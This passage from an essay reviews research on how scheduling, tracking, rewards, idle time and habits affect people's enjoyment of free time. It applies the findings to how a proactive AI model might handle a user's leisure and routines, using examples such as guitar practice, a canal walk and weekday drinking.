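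To test the effect of such beliefs, Tonietto and colleagues gave 458 students what looked like a newspaper article and then showed them a funny cat video. Students who read about coffee makers rated their enjoyment of the video at 64 out of 100, compared with 55 for those who read that leisure was wasteful and 54 for those who read that it was unproductive. Students who read that leisure was productive rated their enjoyment at 63, so praising leisure as useful did not increase their enjoyment.

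The gloomy articles may have put people in a bad mood or hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. A further experiment with 351 students therefore used a cheerful article, which argued that leisure was wasteful and all the better for it. Enjoyment still fell, from 67 to 59. The effects in both experiments were modest (d = 0.26 to 0.30), and some comparisons in the first only just reached or just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A replication by another team would be valuable, particularly because Tonietto and Malkoc also ran the calendar studies.

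The belief that leisure is wasteful may not spoil every kind of leisure. In a survey of 199 students, those who held this belief enjoyed seeing friends, relaxing, watching television and hobbies less than other students did, but enjoyed exercise and meditation about as much. Tonietto and colleagues think this is because exercise and meditation serve a further purpose, so they don't seem useless. This fits the distinction between activities with an outside result and those without one. But the link between the belief and lower enjoyment was weak (r = −0.16, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), and the experiments used only cat videos and the game Tetris, so it is still a guess that exercise is unaffected.

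There is also some evidence that unfinished work spoils leisure less than people expect. *Worth the Wait?* describes experiments in which people expected unfinished work to ruin their fun, but those who played a game before a laborious task, or had a massage before midterm exams, enjoyed it about as much as those who did so afterwards.

### Prizes for drawing

Research on rewards is older and much larger. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, with no certificates on offer, the children who had been promised one spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the others did.

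Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. Rewards for doing a task, finishing it or doing it well all reduced how much people chose to do it afterwards, with effect sizes of −0.40, −0.36 and −0.28 respectively. Rewards for doing or finishing a task also reduced how interesting people said it was, but by less (−0.15 and −0.17). Positive feedback improved both measures.

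Judy Cameron and colleagues disputed this in 2001. They analysed much of the same literature and concluded that rewards were not generally harmful. Rewards for dull tasks even made people more likely to carry on with them, which makes sense, because there is little enjoyment in a dull task for a reward to spoil.

Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, reviewed 142 laboratory experiments and mostly supported Deci's view. Rewards reduced how much people later chose to do the activity (d = −0.28), but the overall results on self-reported enjoyment didn't strongly support either side. Unexpected rewards had almost no effect on later behaviour (−0.04), and positive feedback increased how much people chose to do the activity (0.33). An assistant therefore seems more likely to undermine a user's motivation by promising a badge in advance than by giving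 an unplanned compliment.

### What goes wrong when it does

According to a summary quoted in Augustin's *Consequences of Measuring*, Etkin's explanation is that measuring an enjoyable activity draws attention to output, which makes the activity feel more like work and therefore less enjoyable. To test whether a page count is simply distracting, Etkin asked some readers to keep an eight-digit number in mind. They read less but enjoyed it no less, so distraction alone doesn't explain her result. The test is less decisive about what does, since a page count differs from a string of digits in several ways, including that it shows readers how they are doing.

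The best support for the idea that leisure starts to feel like work comes from another of Etkin's experiments, in which 310 people read for eight minutes. She described the reading to some as fun, to others as useful and educational, and to the rest not at all. People who saw a page count enjoyed the reading less, unless she had described it as useful. The car wash result also fits this idea. But Tonietto and Malkoc concede that they cannot tell from their statistics which came first. People may stop looking forward to an outing because it feels like a chore, or call it a chore because they have stopped looking forward to it.

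The third explanation is that an outside reason displaces a person's own. A child who draws to get a certificate may conclude that the certificate is why they draw, and stop when there isn't one. The difference between promised and surprise rewards is good evidence for this, because a reward that nobody expected can't have been the reason for drawing. But this explanation doesn't fit the calendar studies well. Nobody offered the coffee drinkers anything extra for arriving at 6:45, and they still enjoyed the break less. Rewards also have a clearer effect on what people do later than on how much they say they enjoy themselves, whereas the calendar studies mostly measured feelings. Quite possibly, rewards and scheduling affect leisure through separate processes.

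Tonietto and Malkoc also considered whether people resent losing their freedom. Scheduling had the same effect when people made the plans themselves, and the effect was no stronger in people who generally resent restrictions, so resentment is unlikely to be the main cause.

What an assistant should change depends on why planning or measuring spoils leisure. If the problem is attention to output, the assistant can stop showing the user the count. If clock times make leisure feel like work, it can say "this afternoon" instead. If the problem is having outside reasons for the activity, it should drop the badges, and the other two changes wouldn't help much.

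### Streaks, sleep scores and extra steps

Tracking also does people a lot of good. In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ferguson and colleagues combined 39 earlier reviews covering about 164,000 people and found that activity trackers got people walking roughly 1,800 more steps a day and helped them lose about a kilogram. For someone whose doctor prescribed walking, those benefits easily outweigh a small loss of enjoyment.

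The evidence on well-being is more mixed. Jain, Pradhan and colleagues pooled 88 studies in *Self-quantification and consumer well-being* and found that people who tracked themselves had slightly higher well-being (r = 0.15). Tracking would account for only about 2 per cent of the differences in well-being between people, and results varied enormously between studies. Tracking was also associated with more worry about body image, which was associated with lower self-esteem and well-being. The benefits were smaller in student samples, and Etkin relied heavily on students, which may partly explain why her results look more negative than the wider literature.

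The benefits may not last. Woolley et al. (2025), in *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains*, cite a very large trial of ways to get people exercising, in which only 8 per cent of the interventions still had an effect after four weeks. They ask whether enjoyment might be the best predictor of who sticks with an activity. If it is, an assistant that makes an activity less enjoyable to get the user to do it more often could lead them to do it less.

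Many apps use streaks to keep people going. In seven studies, Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch (2023) showed that people were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed an unbroken streak than a broken one, even when they had done the same things and only the log differed. Keeping the streak had become a goal of its own. The effect was stronger when people blamed themselves for the break, and weaker when the app let them repair it. Missing a Sunday does no harm to a guitarist's playing, but an app that tracks streaks turns it into a loss and gives them a reason to skip Monday too.

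Sleep is a useful comparison because trying harder at it can make it worse. In 2017 Kelly Baron and colleagues described three patients whose pursuit of good sleep-tracker readings seemed to be adding to their insomnia, and suggested the name "orthosomnia". Three patients cannot show how common this is. Jain and colleagues list one study in which students' sense of well-being fell after they used sleep apps, and another in which sleep did not differ significantly between users and non-users. An anxious sleeper may do better without a score, but most people with a sleep tracker are probably fine.

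### When the number takes over

Nearly all this research measures enjoyment or output. Nguyen, who used racquetball to explain striving play, worries about value capture, which could leave both intact. In value capture, someone whose values are rich, subtle and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and they start making decisions by the simpler version. One of his examples is a person who buys a Fitbit for their health and ends up trying to raise their step count instead.

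Nguyen objects that measures such as step counts are not designed for the particular person using them. Organisations need measures that mean the same thing everywhere, so they leave out what is particular to one person's life. Someone who adopts such a measure as their own value stops adjusting what they care about in light of experience, and in effect lets someone else decide it. Games also set simple goals, but players drop those goals when the game ends, whereas a daily step target starts again every day.

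A user might play the guitar because the old songs remind them of a flat they once shared with friends. Then an app starts counting their minutes. A year later they are running through scales at ten to midnight to save a streak, and they feel terrific about it. A survey of enjoyment would count this as a success, even though they have stopped playing the songs that were their reason for picking up the guitar.

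One reply is that people often fail to act on a vague value. Many intend for years to play more music and never do. A crude target of ten minutes a day might get them started, and they could then discover what they love about it. People can also use numbers without being ruled by them. Flora and Brown's cyclists tracked about four measures over a year and still described cycling as fun. Nguyen could answer that these people had exercised for decades and knew what they liked before they had a cycling computer, while a beginner who gets the guitar and the app on the same day has much less sense of what they enjoy apart from the app's targets. That seems right, and it suggests that value capture is mainly a danger early on, or when someone's interest is already fading.

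A conversational assistant has an advantage over a pedometer because it can remember a description in words. "Plays old songs for fun, doesn't want lessons" captures what the user values much better than "140 minutes a week" does. But a description can also replace the user's own understanding of why they play. If an assistant keeps telling someone that they play for nostalgia, they may come to believe it and forget the reasons they never mentioned.

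### The guitar and the assistant

On the Saturday in June, the assistant considered offering the user ten minutes of daily exercises for cleaner chord changes. The students in Tonietto and colleagues' ratings tended to see hobbies as things people do for their own sake, so playing the guitar should be the kind of leisure that is most easily harmed. The offer sets a fixed amount of practice and a daily schedule, and it hints that the playing should have a goal. If the average results hold for this user, they would practise more, enjoy it slightly less, and perhaps play less after giving up the exercises. That would be worthwhile for someone who wants cleaner chord changes, but this user said they just liked playing, so for them the exercises would have only drawbacks.

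Another user might complain that they never get round to playing the guitar. The coffee experiment suggests that the assistant should offer to keep part of Saturday afternoon free for it, and fix a time only if the afternoons keep passing without the user playing.

It is unclear how much of this applies to an assistant that talks. The experiments tested calendars, counters and articles, mostly for minutes and at most for a few days, while people may use an assistant for years. They might get used to its remarks, or the remarks might wear them down. Unlike a counter, an assistant can also speak kindly. Matthew Jörke and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested Bloom, an exercise app with an AI coach, on 54 people for four weeks. Activity rose by similar amounts with and without the coach, but the people who had it reported more enjoyment and were easier on themselves. That is encouraging, though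 exercise has a result beyond the activity itself, and these people had signed up for help with it.

An assistant can also track much more of a person's life than a pedometer can. Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024), in *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, found that people prefer to track behaviour they consider important, within their control and not too private. Somebody who buys a running watch has chosen to track their running. An assistant connected to a person's calendar and phone can also track their pottering around town, which they never chose to have tracked.

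In Etkin's study, students whose pedometers were taped over enjoyed their walks more than students who could see the numbers, even though the taped pedometers still recorded every step. An assistant could likewise know that the user has played on forty Saturdays and never mention it. However, the students with taped pedometers thought they were only checking whether the device was comfortable, while the user would know that the assistant was keeping count.

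## Is idle time worth leaving empty?

Idle time is time in which a person has no task, chosen or imposed. The user spent most of that Saturday in June doing something, even if it was only watching videos, so little of the day was idle. Ten minutes on a bench halfway round town would count, as would the time on the sofa before the user picked up the phone. An assistant can easily fill such time because there is no activity to interrupt.

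A person might want idle time left empty because it rests them, cheers them up or helps them think. Or they might want it left empty because it belongs to them, whether or not it does them any good. Psychologists have tested only the benefits, with mixed results.

### Twenty minutes in a room

*Thinking about thinking* (Hatano, Ogulmus and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments with 259 students in Japan and Britain. In the basic version, a student handed over their phone and watch and sat alone in a room for 20 minutes. They could think about anything, but they couldn't sleep, eat or walk about. Students' predictions of how enjoyable and absorbing the wait would be averaged 2.67 on a seven-point scale, and their ratings afterwards averaged 3.34. Students also underestimated the wait when they sat in a dark booth wearing noise-proof headphones (2.80 predicted, 3.73 rated), and the gap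 was widest in Britain (3.38 and 4.66).

To check whether the students were simply relieved that the wait was over, Hatano and colleagues also asked the British students for a rating partway through. It was already higher than predicted.

In the last experiment, 60 students expected to enjoy reading internet news much more than just thinking, and 87 per cent chose a lottery that made news more likely. Those who got the news rated it 4.01, and those who only had their thoughts rated the time 3.75. The groups of 30 were too small to show that the two were equally good, but the news was not the improvement most students had expected. Waiting users may therefore accept an assistant's offer of something to read because they overestimate how much more they will enjoy it than thinking.

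These findings don't show that doing nothing is especially enjoyable. Outside Britain, average ratings were below the midpoint of the scale, and no wait lasted longer than 20 minutes.

Timothy Wilson and colleagues had drawn a gloomier conclusion in *Just think* (2014). In their best-known experiment, 42 people felt an electric shock and said they would pay to avoid another. Each then sat alone for 15 minutes with a button that delivered the same shock. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women pressed it at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times.

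In a reply published the same year, Kieran Fox and colleagues noted that Wilson's participants had rated their thinking near the middle of the scale, which hardly makes it aversive. More than half of the people in the shock experiment never touched the button, and someone who pressed it once in fifteen minutes may have been curious. Still, Wilson's participants enjoyed ordinary pastimes much more than thinking, and Hatano and colleagues don't dispute that. Most people seem to find fifteen minutes with nothing to do tolerable, though a few can't stand it.

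### When the mind wanders

The usual evidence that idle thought makes people unhappy is *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (2010), by Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert. Their phone app contacted 2,250 adults at random moments and asked how they felt, what they were doing and whether they were thinking about something else. People's minds were wandering in 47 per cent of the answers, and they were less happy at those moments. They were about as happy during pleasant daydreams as when concentrating, but less happy during neutral and unpleasant ones. Low mood tended to follow the wandering, which suggests that the wandering was at least partly the cause.

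But the app asked people whether they were thinking about something other than what they were doing. Their answers mostly measure distraction from an activity, like a commuter worrying about the gas bill, and are weaker evidence about someone sitting on a bench with nothing to be distracted from. If anything, the result should make an assistant more cautious about interrupting, since a message about the half-marathon would take a walker's mind off the walk.

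Some people do suffer when left to think. Hatano and colleagues mention those prone to rumination, a vicious cycle of negative thoughts. An interruption could help them.

### Leaving a problem alone

Setting a problem aside seems to help people solve it. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined experiments on "incubation", a break between two attempts at the same problem, and found that the break helped on average. It helped more with tasks that have many possible answers, such as thinking of uses for a brick, than with word or visual puzzles. It also helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand.

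People didn't have to be idle to benefit from the break, though. A demanding task reduced the benefit, but with word puzzles an easy task worked better than rest, so someone stuck on a crossword might do better to wash the dishes than to lie down.

A popular explanation is that the mind wanders during the break and produces ideas. It draws heavily on Benjamin Baird and colleagues' *Inspired by Distraction* (2012), in which 145 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, took a 12-minute break and tried again. Those who spent the break on an easy, tedious task improved most on the objects they had already seen, and Baird's team credited mind-wandering. The people who rested showed no such improvement, so even the original experiment did not support doing nothing.

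Later studies did not find the effect. Across three studies, Bridget Smeekens and Michael Kane (2016) found that people whose minds wandered more during a break were no more creative after it. In *What Are the Benefits of Mind Wandering to Creativity?* (2021), Samuel Murray and colleagues reported two experiments modelled on Baird's and found no evidence that mind-wandering during the break helped. Hatano and colleagues still cite Baird's experiment when they list the benefits people miss by avoiding their own thoughts. An assistant shouldn't promise users that letting their minds wander will give them ideas.

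### Switching off after work

There is better evidence that people need time away from their jobs. The psychologist Sabine Sonnentag studies "psychological detachment," which means being mentally as well as physically away from work. In a diary study with Ute-Vera Bayer (2005), 87 people reported on three working days. On evenings when they had detached from work, they went to bed in a better mood and less tired. Many later studies have linked detachment to less exhaustion and better sleep.

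Most of this research is correlational, and an easy day at work probably makes it easier both to switch off and to sleep. A larger problem for anyone defending idle time is that detachment requires only an evening without work, which doesn't have to be empty. The questionnaire that Sonnentag published with Charlotte Fritz in 2007 lists "mastery", meaning learning something or taking on a challenge, as another experience that helps people recover, and Spanish lessons would qualify. Sonnentag's research therefore gives an assistant good reason to hold back a message about Monday's meeting, but little reason to hold back a Spanish lesson.

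### Swiping to the next video

People often reach for their phones when they're bored. In *Fast-Forward to Boredom*, Tam and Inzlicht (2024) ran seven experiments with 1,223 people to test whether this relieves boredom. In the first, 140 people spent ten minutes with a set of dull videos and ten with a set of interesting ones. They typically skipped to the next video eight times in the dull set and four times in the interesting one, so boredom drives switching.

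University students were more bored and less satisfied when they could switch between short videos than when they had to stay with one. This held even when they picked videos they liked on YouTube. The results were less conclusive for online articles and for people outside universities, so switching may not have this effect on everyone who scrolls.

These experiments compared switching with watching one thing, and no participants sat and did nothing. The Psychologist reports that Tam and Inzlicht compare watching without switching to being in a cinema, where people settle in because they know they'll be there for a while. So the research supports watching a film rather than forty clips, but it doesn't show that the user would have been less bored with the phone in another room.

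### How much free time is too much?

People with more free time are not always more satisfied with their lives. In *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021) first looked at 13,639 working Americans who had said how much free time they had on a workday. Satisfaction with life rose with free time up to about two hours and then levelled off. The slight decline after that was not statistically significant.

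They then used time diaries from 21,736 Americans, including people without jobs, and again found that the benefit of extra free time shrank and eventually reversed. Sharif told The Washington Post (2021) that the best amount was around two to five hours a day, and that well-being began to fall above five. She and her colleagues did not treat these as exact limits.

The differences are tiny. In the survey of workers, the amount of free time accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction. Workers with two hours of free time scored about 0.18 points higher on a four-point scale than those with none. By comparison, married people scored 0.29 points higher than unmarried people.

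What people did with the time also mattered. In an online experiment, Sharif and colleagues asked people to imagine having either three and a half or seven free hours every day for at least six months. People who imagined spending seven hours on television or the computer expected to feel worse than those with three and a half, but people who imagined exercise or a hobby did not. Sharif and colleagues attribute the harm to feeling unproductive, and UCLA Anderson Review repeats their warning that exhausted readers who quit every obligation may end up just as unhappy.

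This might justify designing an assistant to fill a long afternoon with something worthwhile for a newly retired person who is at a loss. It applies less clearly to the user in June, who has one free Saturday, because Sharif's experiment was about an imagined life with seven free hours every day. "Free time" in these studies also includes seeing friends, watching sport and playing games, so they provide little evidence about time spent doing nothing. A hobby counted as productive, so by that standard the guitar was fine as it was.

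### AI and the lunch break

Most research on how AI affects spare time concerns chatbots that wait for a prompt, because assistants that act without one are new. Even chatbots can take up people's breaks. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026, *Harvard Business Review*) describes an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. The researchers observed the office two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews.

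The company paid for AI tools but didn't make anyone use them. Employees began prompting during lunch, in meetings and while a file loaded. Some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. Typing a line to a chatbot felt more like chatting than working, and some employees realized only in hindsight that their breaks no longer refreshed them.

Ye told Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school that one contrast surprised her most. People described momentum and new abilities while prompting, but when they looked back over their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to disconnect. If that is typical, an assistant that asks for a thumbs up after each suggestion could collect many approvals from a user it is wearing out.

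The study covers a single company in an industry full of AI enthusiasts, with no comparison group and no count of hours. It is good evidence that work can spread into breaks this way, but it can't show how often that happens. Ranganathan and Ye recommend "intentional pauses" as a remedy, but their example fills the pause with work. Before a major decision, staff must produce a counterargument and a link to the organisation's goals.

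In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to measure AI's effect on working hours across the American economy, excluding the technology sector. They ranked occupations by how much ChatGPT could help with their tasks, and compared time diaries from 2022 and 2023. Moving from an occupation a quarter of the way up the ranking to one three-quarters of the way up was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. In their data from 2004 to 2023, the lost leisure was mostly time away from screens, including relaxing and socialising.

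An extra 3.75 hours is more than a tenth of the average working week in Jiang and colleagues' sample, which is a surprisingly large change for a chatbot's first year. They also measured whether people's jobs were exposed to AI, not whether anyone used it, so something else that happened to office workers in 2023 could have caused the increase.

Later data make the result look doubtful. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that Americans in jobs exposed to AI were already working longer hours before large language models arrived, and that the link between exposure and hours weakened markedly afterwards. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) matched Danish surveys of chatbot use to official employment records. It found no effect on recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch and could rule out one larger than 2 per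 cent. Such records would miss a prompt sent during lunch, so Ranganathan and Ye could still be right about breaks even if the working week hasn't grown.

There is also evidence that AI gives people time back. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it cut their working time by an average of 3.8 per cent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Suh and Oh found almost no correlation between the time a worker saved and any change in output, and they conclude that workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. Their measure of working time left out breaks and idle time, so some of the time saved may well have been idle. The figures are the workers' own estimates, and about half of the users had saved little or no time.

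Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by roughly four and a half (150 log points) and did not change the time spent on productive sites. They infer that ChatGPT made chores such as research and job-hunting quicker, which freed time for fun.

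The size of that estimate is one reason for caution. Another is that if productive browsing took as long as before, the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something else, perhaps time on other websites, on the phone or away from any screen. Blank and colleagues couldn't observe phone use or anything people did offline, so some of the extra browsing may have replaced idle time such as sitting in the garden.

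The Korean workers and the American technology staff may differ mainly in whether their work ever runs out. Suh and Oh suggest that people with a fixed amount to do finish it sooner and then rest. At Ranganathan and Ye's company, there was always another idea to try, and AI made it easy to try. A person who has given an assistant a list of goals is more like the technology staff, because there is always another run or Spanish lesson to do. A proactive assistant also removes the small effort of thinking of the next thing to do, and that effort may have been the only thing that kept work out of some of those lunch breaks.

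### Time that needs no excuse

There is modest evidence that idle time is useful. Most of it shows that people need breaks from hard problems and evenings away from their jobs, but that time doesn't have to be empty, since washing up or a Spanish lesson can provide both. Only Hatano and colleagues tested doing nothing and found something in its favor, which is that it is less dull than people expect.

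An assistant that left idle time alone only because that time was useful would also have a reason to manage it. It could schedule twelve minutes on a bench before the user's next attempt at a difficult email, or replace the bench with the washing-up once that proved more effective in studies. O'Connor called this kind of rest for the sake of work domesticated idleness, and it would leave the user with no goal-free time.

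The argument that idle time belongs to the person doesn't depend on whether idleness is good for them. Someone with a spare room can turn away a lodger without showing that the empty room benefits them, and someone sitting on a bench doesn't owe anyone a reason for being there. This is a claim about who gets to decide how the time is used, so no experiment could establish it, and a finding that idle time has no benefit wouldn't refute it.

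These studies show no serious danger in idle time for most people. The worst that usually happens is boredom, and the link between very long free hours and lower well-being is faint. Evidence of danger could still matter, since most people would accept some intrusion to prevent serious harm. People who spiral into dark thoughts whenever they are alone are an exception, and they may be glad of an assistant that has agreed with them what to do when that happens.

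The claim is also weaker at work. Lunch is the employee's own time, but the employer pays for the minutes while a file loads and can reasonably have a view on how they are used.

Users' time is their own, so they are free to fill it. A retired person with seven empty hours a day might ask for ideas, and a lecture on the value of stillness would not help them. Likewise, if a user sits down on the bench, gets bored after two minutes and asks for the news, the assistant should give it to them, even though Hatano's results suggest that they might have been nearly as content without it.

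## When should an assistant leave a habit alone?

The user in June played the guitar after lunch, as they had for years, and may never have decided to. A habit is behaviour that, after enough repetition, a familiar situation triggers without a fresh decision. Habits are easy for an assistant to spot because they recur at the same time and in the same place, and many look inefficient when judged by the time they take. But a habit can last because the person likes it, or merely because the same surroundings keep triggering it.

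### How a situation takes over from a goal

According to *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021), a habit forms when a person repeats an action that pays off in a particular setting. Each repetition ties the action more closely to the setting in memory, until the setting alone brings the action to mind. The person then tends to do it, although they can stop themselves with enough motivation and opportunity. The original goal need not play any part by then. For example, drivers reach for the seatbelt because they have sat down in the car, and most aren't thinking about crashes.

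In *The pull of the past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) tested this with stale popcorn. They gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of either hour-old or week-old popcorn to eat during 15 minutes of trailers. People liked the stale popcorn less, whether or not they usually ate popcorn at the cinema. Those who rarely did also ate less of it, by about 30 per cent of the box. Among people with a strong popcorn habit, the difference was only about 10 per cent of the box, which could have been chance.

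Another 60 people got the same popcorn while watching music videos in a meeting room. There, even those with a strong cinema habit ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. In a second experiment, 89 cinema-goers had to eat with either their usual hand or the other one. Those with strong habits ate no less stale popcorn than fresh when they used their usual hand. With the other hand they ate less of the stale popcorn than the fresh, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

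The main results only just passed the usual threshold, and later research gives reason for caution. In *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?*, Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024) report that habits which outlive their goals are common in laboratory animals but don't reliably appear in people's ordinary lives. They add that a strong, steady intention can override a habit. So a habit can outlast its purpose, but an assistant shouldn't assume that any particular one has.

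Some psychologists deny that habits ever become independent of goals. Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska give the example of a professor who walks to his usual entrance although he knows it is closed for renovation. They think he still has some leftover goal of using that door. Wood and colleagues reply that nobody could refute this, because however many goals an experiment rules out, a critic can propose another. An assistant that looks for the goal behind every habit has the same problem, because it can always find one and then offer to help with it.

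### How much of a day is habit?

Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave students watches that chimed every hour and asked them to write down what they were doing. They counted an action as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. By that standard, 35 per cent of the actions of 70 students were habits. The figure was 43 per cent in a second study of 209 students, who could list several things at once. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing circumstances, disrupting habits*, cite 47 per cent for people outside universities.

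Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, measured how automatic people's actions felt, whereas the earlier studies measured repetition. They messaged 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week, and asked how automatically each person had started their current activity and how automatically they were carrying it out. People had started 65 per cent of their actions out of habit and were carrying out 88 per cent at least partly on autopilot. The second figure is less striking than it sounds, since even a runner on an unfamiliar route doesn't plan each step. Because the studies measured different things, the rise from 43 to 65 per cent doesn't show that life has become more habitual.

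Most habits suited the people who had them. In *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought* (2025), lead researcher Rebar reports that people had intended 67 per cent of their habitual actions. Silicon Canals, summarising the study, puts habitual but unintended actions at about 17 per cent of all actions.

Even that 17 per cent could include harmless habits as well as bad ones, because the researchers asked whether people had "a plan or a goal" to do what they were doing. Someone who always stops to look at the neighbour's cat has no such plan, and would have been counted with a dieter reaching for the biscuits. The participants were also volunteers, mostly women, who had to judge for themselves how automatic their behaviour was, which is hard to notice.

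### What routines do for people

A habit frees attention for other things. In Wood, Quinn and Kashy's first study, students were thinking about something else during 60 per cent of their habitual actions and 29 per cent of the rest. Their thoughts also wandered more when they drove or watched television out of habit than when they did the same things non-habitually, so the difference wasn't only because easy activities become habits. Asking people to pay attention to a habit can also make them worse at it. Rebar describes a 2017 paper in which people offered an incentive to do well tended to abandon their habits and think about each step, and those who did performed worse.

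Students also felt less stressed during habits, but the difference was tiny (1.51 compared with 1.59 on a five-point scale). The diaries can't show that habits caused the difference, since people probably find familiar things less stressful anyway. Students rated their habits as less important to their goals than their other actions. An assistant that ranks activities by contribution to a goal would therefore tend to put habits near the bottom, including the ones that make the rest of the day easier.

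Habits also keep behaviour steady when people are under strain. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) found that people relied more on their habits, good and bad, when their self-control was low. During exams, students kept to their usual breakfast, whether that was a healthy meal or a pastry. The explanation that willpower is a limited resource has since done badly in large replications, but the observation about exam weeks doesn't depend on it. It suggests that a stressful month is a poor time for an assistant to propose improvements to someone's morning routine.

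Samantha Heintzelman and Laura King found that people who preferred routine reported more meaning in life, and that people reported more meaning at moments when they were doing something routine. These findings are correlational too. People may make routines out of things that already matter to them, such as dinner with their children, or find it easier to keep a routine when life is going well. Scientific American's *Everyday Routines Make Life Feel More Meaningful* describes an experiment in which Heintzelman and King gave some people five mazes with similar solutions, so that they would form a small habit. That is very different from having Sunday lunch together for twenty years, and I wouldn't want an assistant to defend somebody's routine by saying science has shown that it gives their life meaning.

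### The case for stepping in

Some habits do work against what people want, and people often can't stop just by wanting to. Rebar points out that people trying to lose weight have to resist old eating habits repeatedly, and slip easily when distracted or tired. In AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study*, her co-author Benjamin Gardner says that telling people to "try harder" isn't enough, and recommends disrupting whatever triggers the habit. For example, someone who snacks every evening could stay out of the kitchen.

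Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt found good evidence for this in students who moved to a new university. The students kept their habits of exercising, reading the paper and watching television only when the circumstances stayed similar after the move. When the circumstances changed, students in some cases began to act on their intentions instead. The meeting room seems to have had the same effect on the popcorn eaters.

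But a change of scene isn't always the best remedy. Quinn, Pascoe and colleagues (2010), in *Can't control yourself?*, asked people to keep a diary of how they resisted things they didn't want to do. Removing the source of a temptation or looking elsewhere worked for temptations, but watching for slips and thinking "don't do it" worked best for strong habits. A message that arrives just as the habit is about to start might help with that, but a general reminder at breakfast probably wouldn't.

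Digital tools for forming habits have had modest results in trials. Katarzyna Stawarz, Anna Cox and Ann Blandford (2015) followed 133 people for four weeks as they tried to form a simple daily habit. Reminders helped people repeat the action but hindered it from becoming automatic, while tying it to something they already did made it more automatic. Someone who relies on phone prompts has less need to learn another cue. An assistant that reminds someone to stretch every morning may therefore have to keep doing so indefinitely.

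In the largest relevant trial, Melissa Oldham and colleagues (2024) recommended either an app called Drink Less or a health-service web page to 5,602 heavier drinkers in Britain. Assuming that people who dropped out kept drinking as before, the app group had cut down by about one more unit a week than the web-page group after six months, a difference that could have been chance. When they instead estimated the missing answers, the difference was two units and statistically significant. Both differences are small compared with how much these people drank, though an app costs very little to offer.

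Averages may also hide differences between people. *From daily diaries to flexible curves*, which describes a randomised trial that used diaries and a phone app to weaken snacking habits, stresses that no two people changed in the same way.

All these people had agreed to change something. Silicon Canals reports a warning from Rebar and colleagues that disrupting a habit is likely to work only if the person already wants to stop. Someone who still wants a biscuit, for example, will walk to the shop for one. An assistant therefore has a practical reason not to rearrange a person's surroundings uninvited, besides how the person would feel on finding out.

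### The slow way to work

Suppose a user walks to work along a canal, which takes twelve minutes longer than the main road. They have told the assistant that they like the canal. The assistant knows the main road is faster, and the user almost certainly does too.

The assistant should leave this habit alone. The user needs to reach the office, but they have already said they care about the walk as well. Suggesting the road again each morning would treat a settled preference as an oversight. The assistant also shouldn't take the preference as a request to improve the walk, for example by suggesting a podcast about canals.

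The assistant can still help if the facts change. If the towpath is closed for repairs, the user may walk there anyway out of habit, so a warning before they leave is useful. If they have an early meeting and ask for the quickest route, the assistant should give them the road route for that day without concluding that they no longer like the canal. A run of assaults on the towpath would justify speaking up without being asked, and the user could then decide whether the walk was worth the risk.

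### The nightly drink

Another user pours a large glass of wine every night after the children are in bed. They have told the assistant they want to stop on weekdays and would like help.

Here the user has stated a goal about the habit itself, so the assistant would fail to help if it stayed silent. It could begin by asking what usually happens just before the first glass. If the user always drinks on the sofa with the television on, they might start the evening in another room or put a different drink within reach. If the assistant orders the groceries, it could offer to leave wine out of the midweek shop, a single change that doesn't require a message every night. The user might also want a short prompt at half past eight, which Quinn and colleagues' findings make reasonable as long as the user chose it and can switch it off.

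The request covers only weekday wine, so it doesn't give the assistant a reason to comment on a glass at a wedding or to fill the wine-free evenings with Spanish practice. If the user asks one Wednesday to put wine back on the list, this becomes a case of self-binding, which raises the separate question of which of the user's wishes should count.

If the user had never asked, a nightly glass of wine alone would give the assistant little reason to say anything, because adults know wine is bad for them. If the user said on three mornings that they wished they hadn't had it, the assistant could reasonably ask once whether they wanted help. Their regret is evidence about what they want, though people also complain about habits they don't intend to give up. A risk of serious harm would justify saying more. If the user mentioned starting a medicine that is dangerous with alcohol, the assistant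 should tell them at once. If they were drinking heavily every day, it should urge them to see a doctor before stopping, because withdrawal can be dangerous.

### The inefficient breakfast

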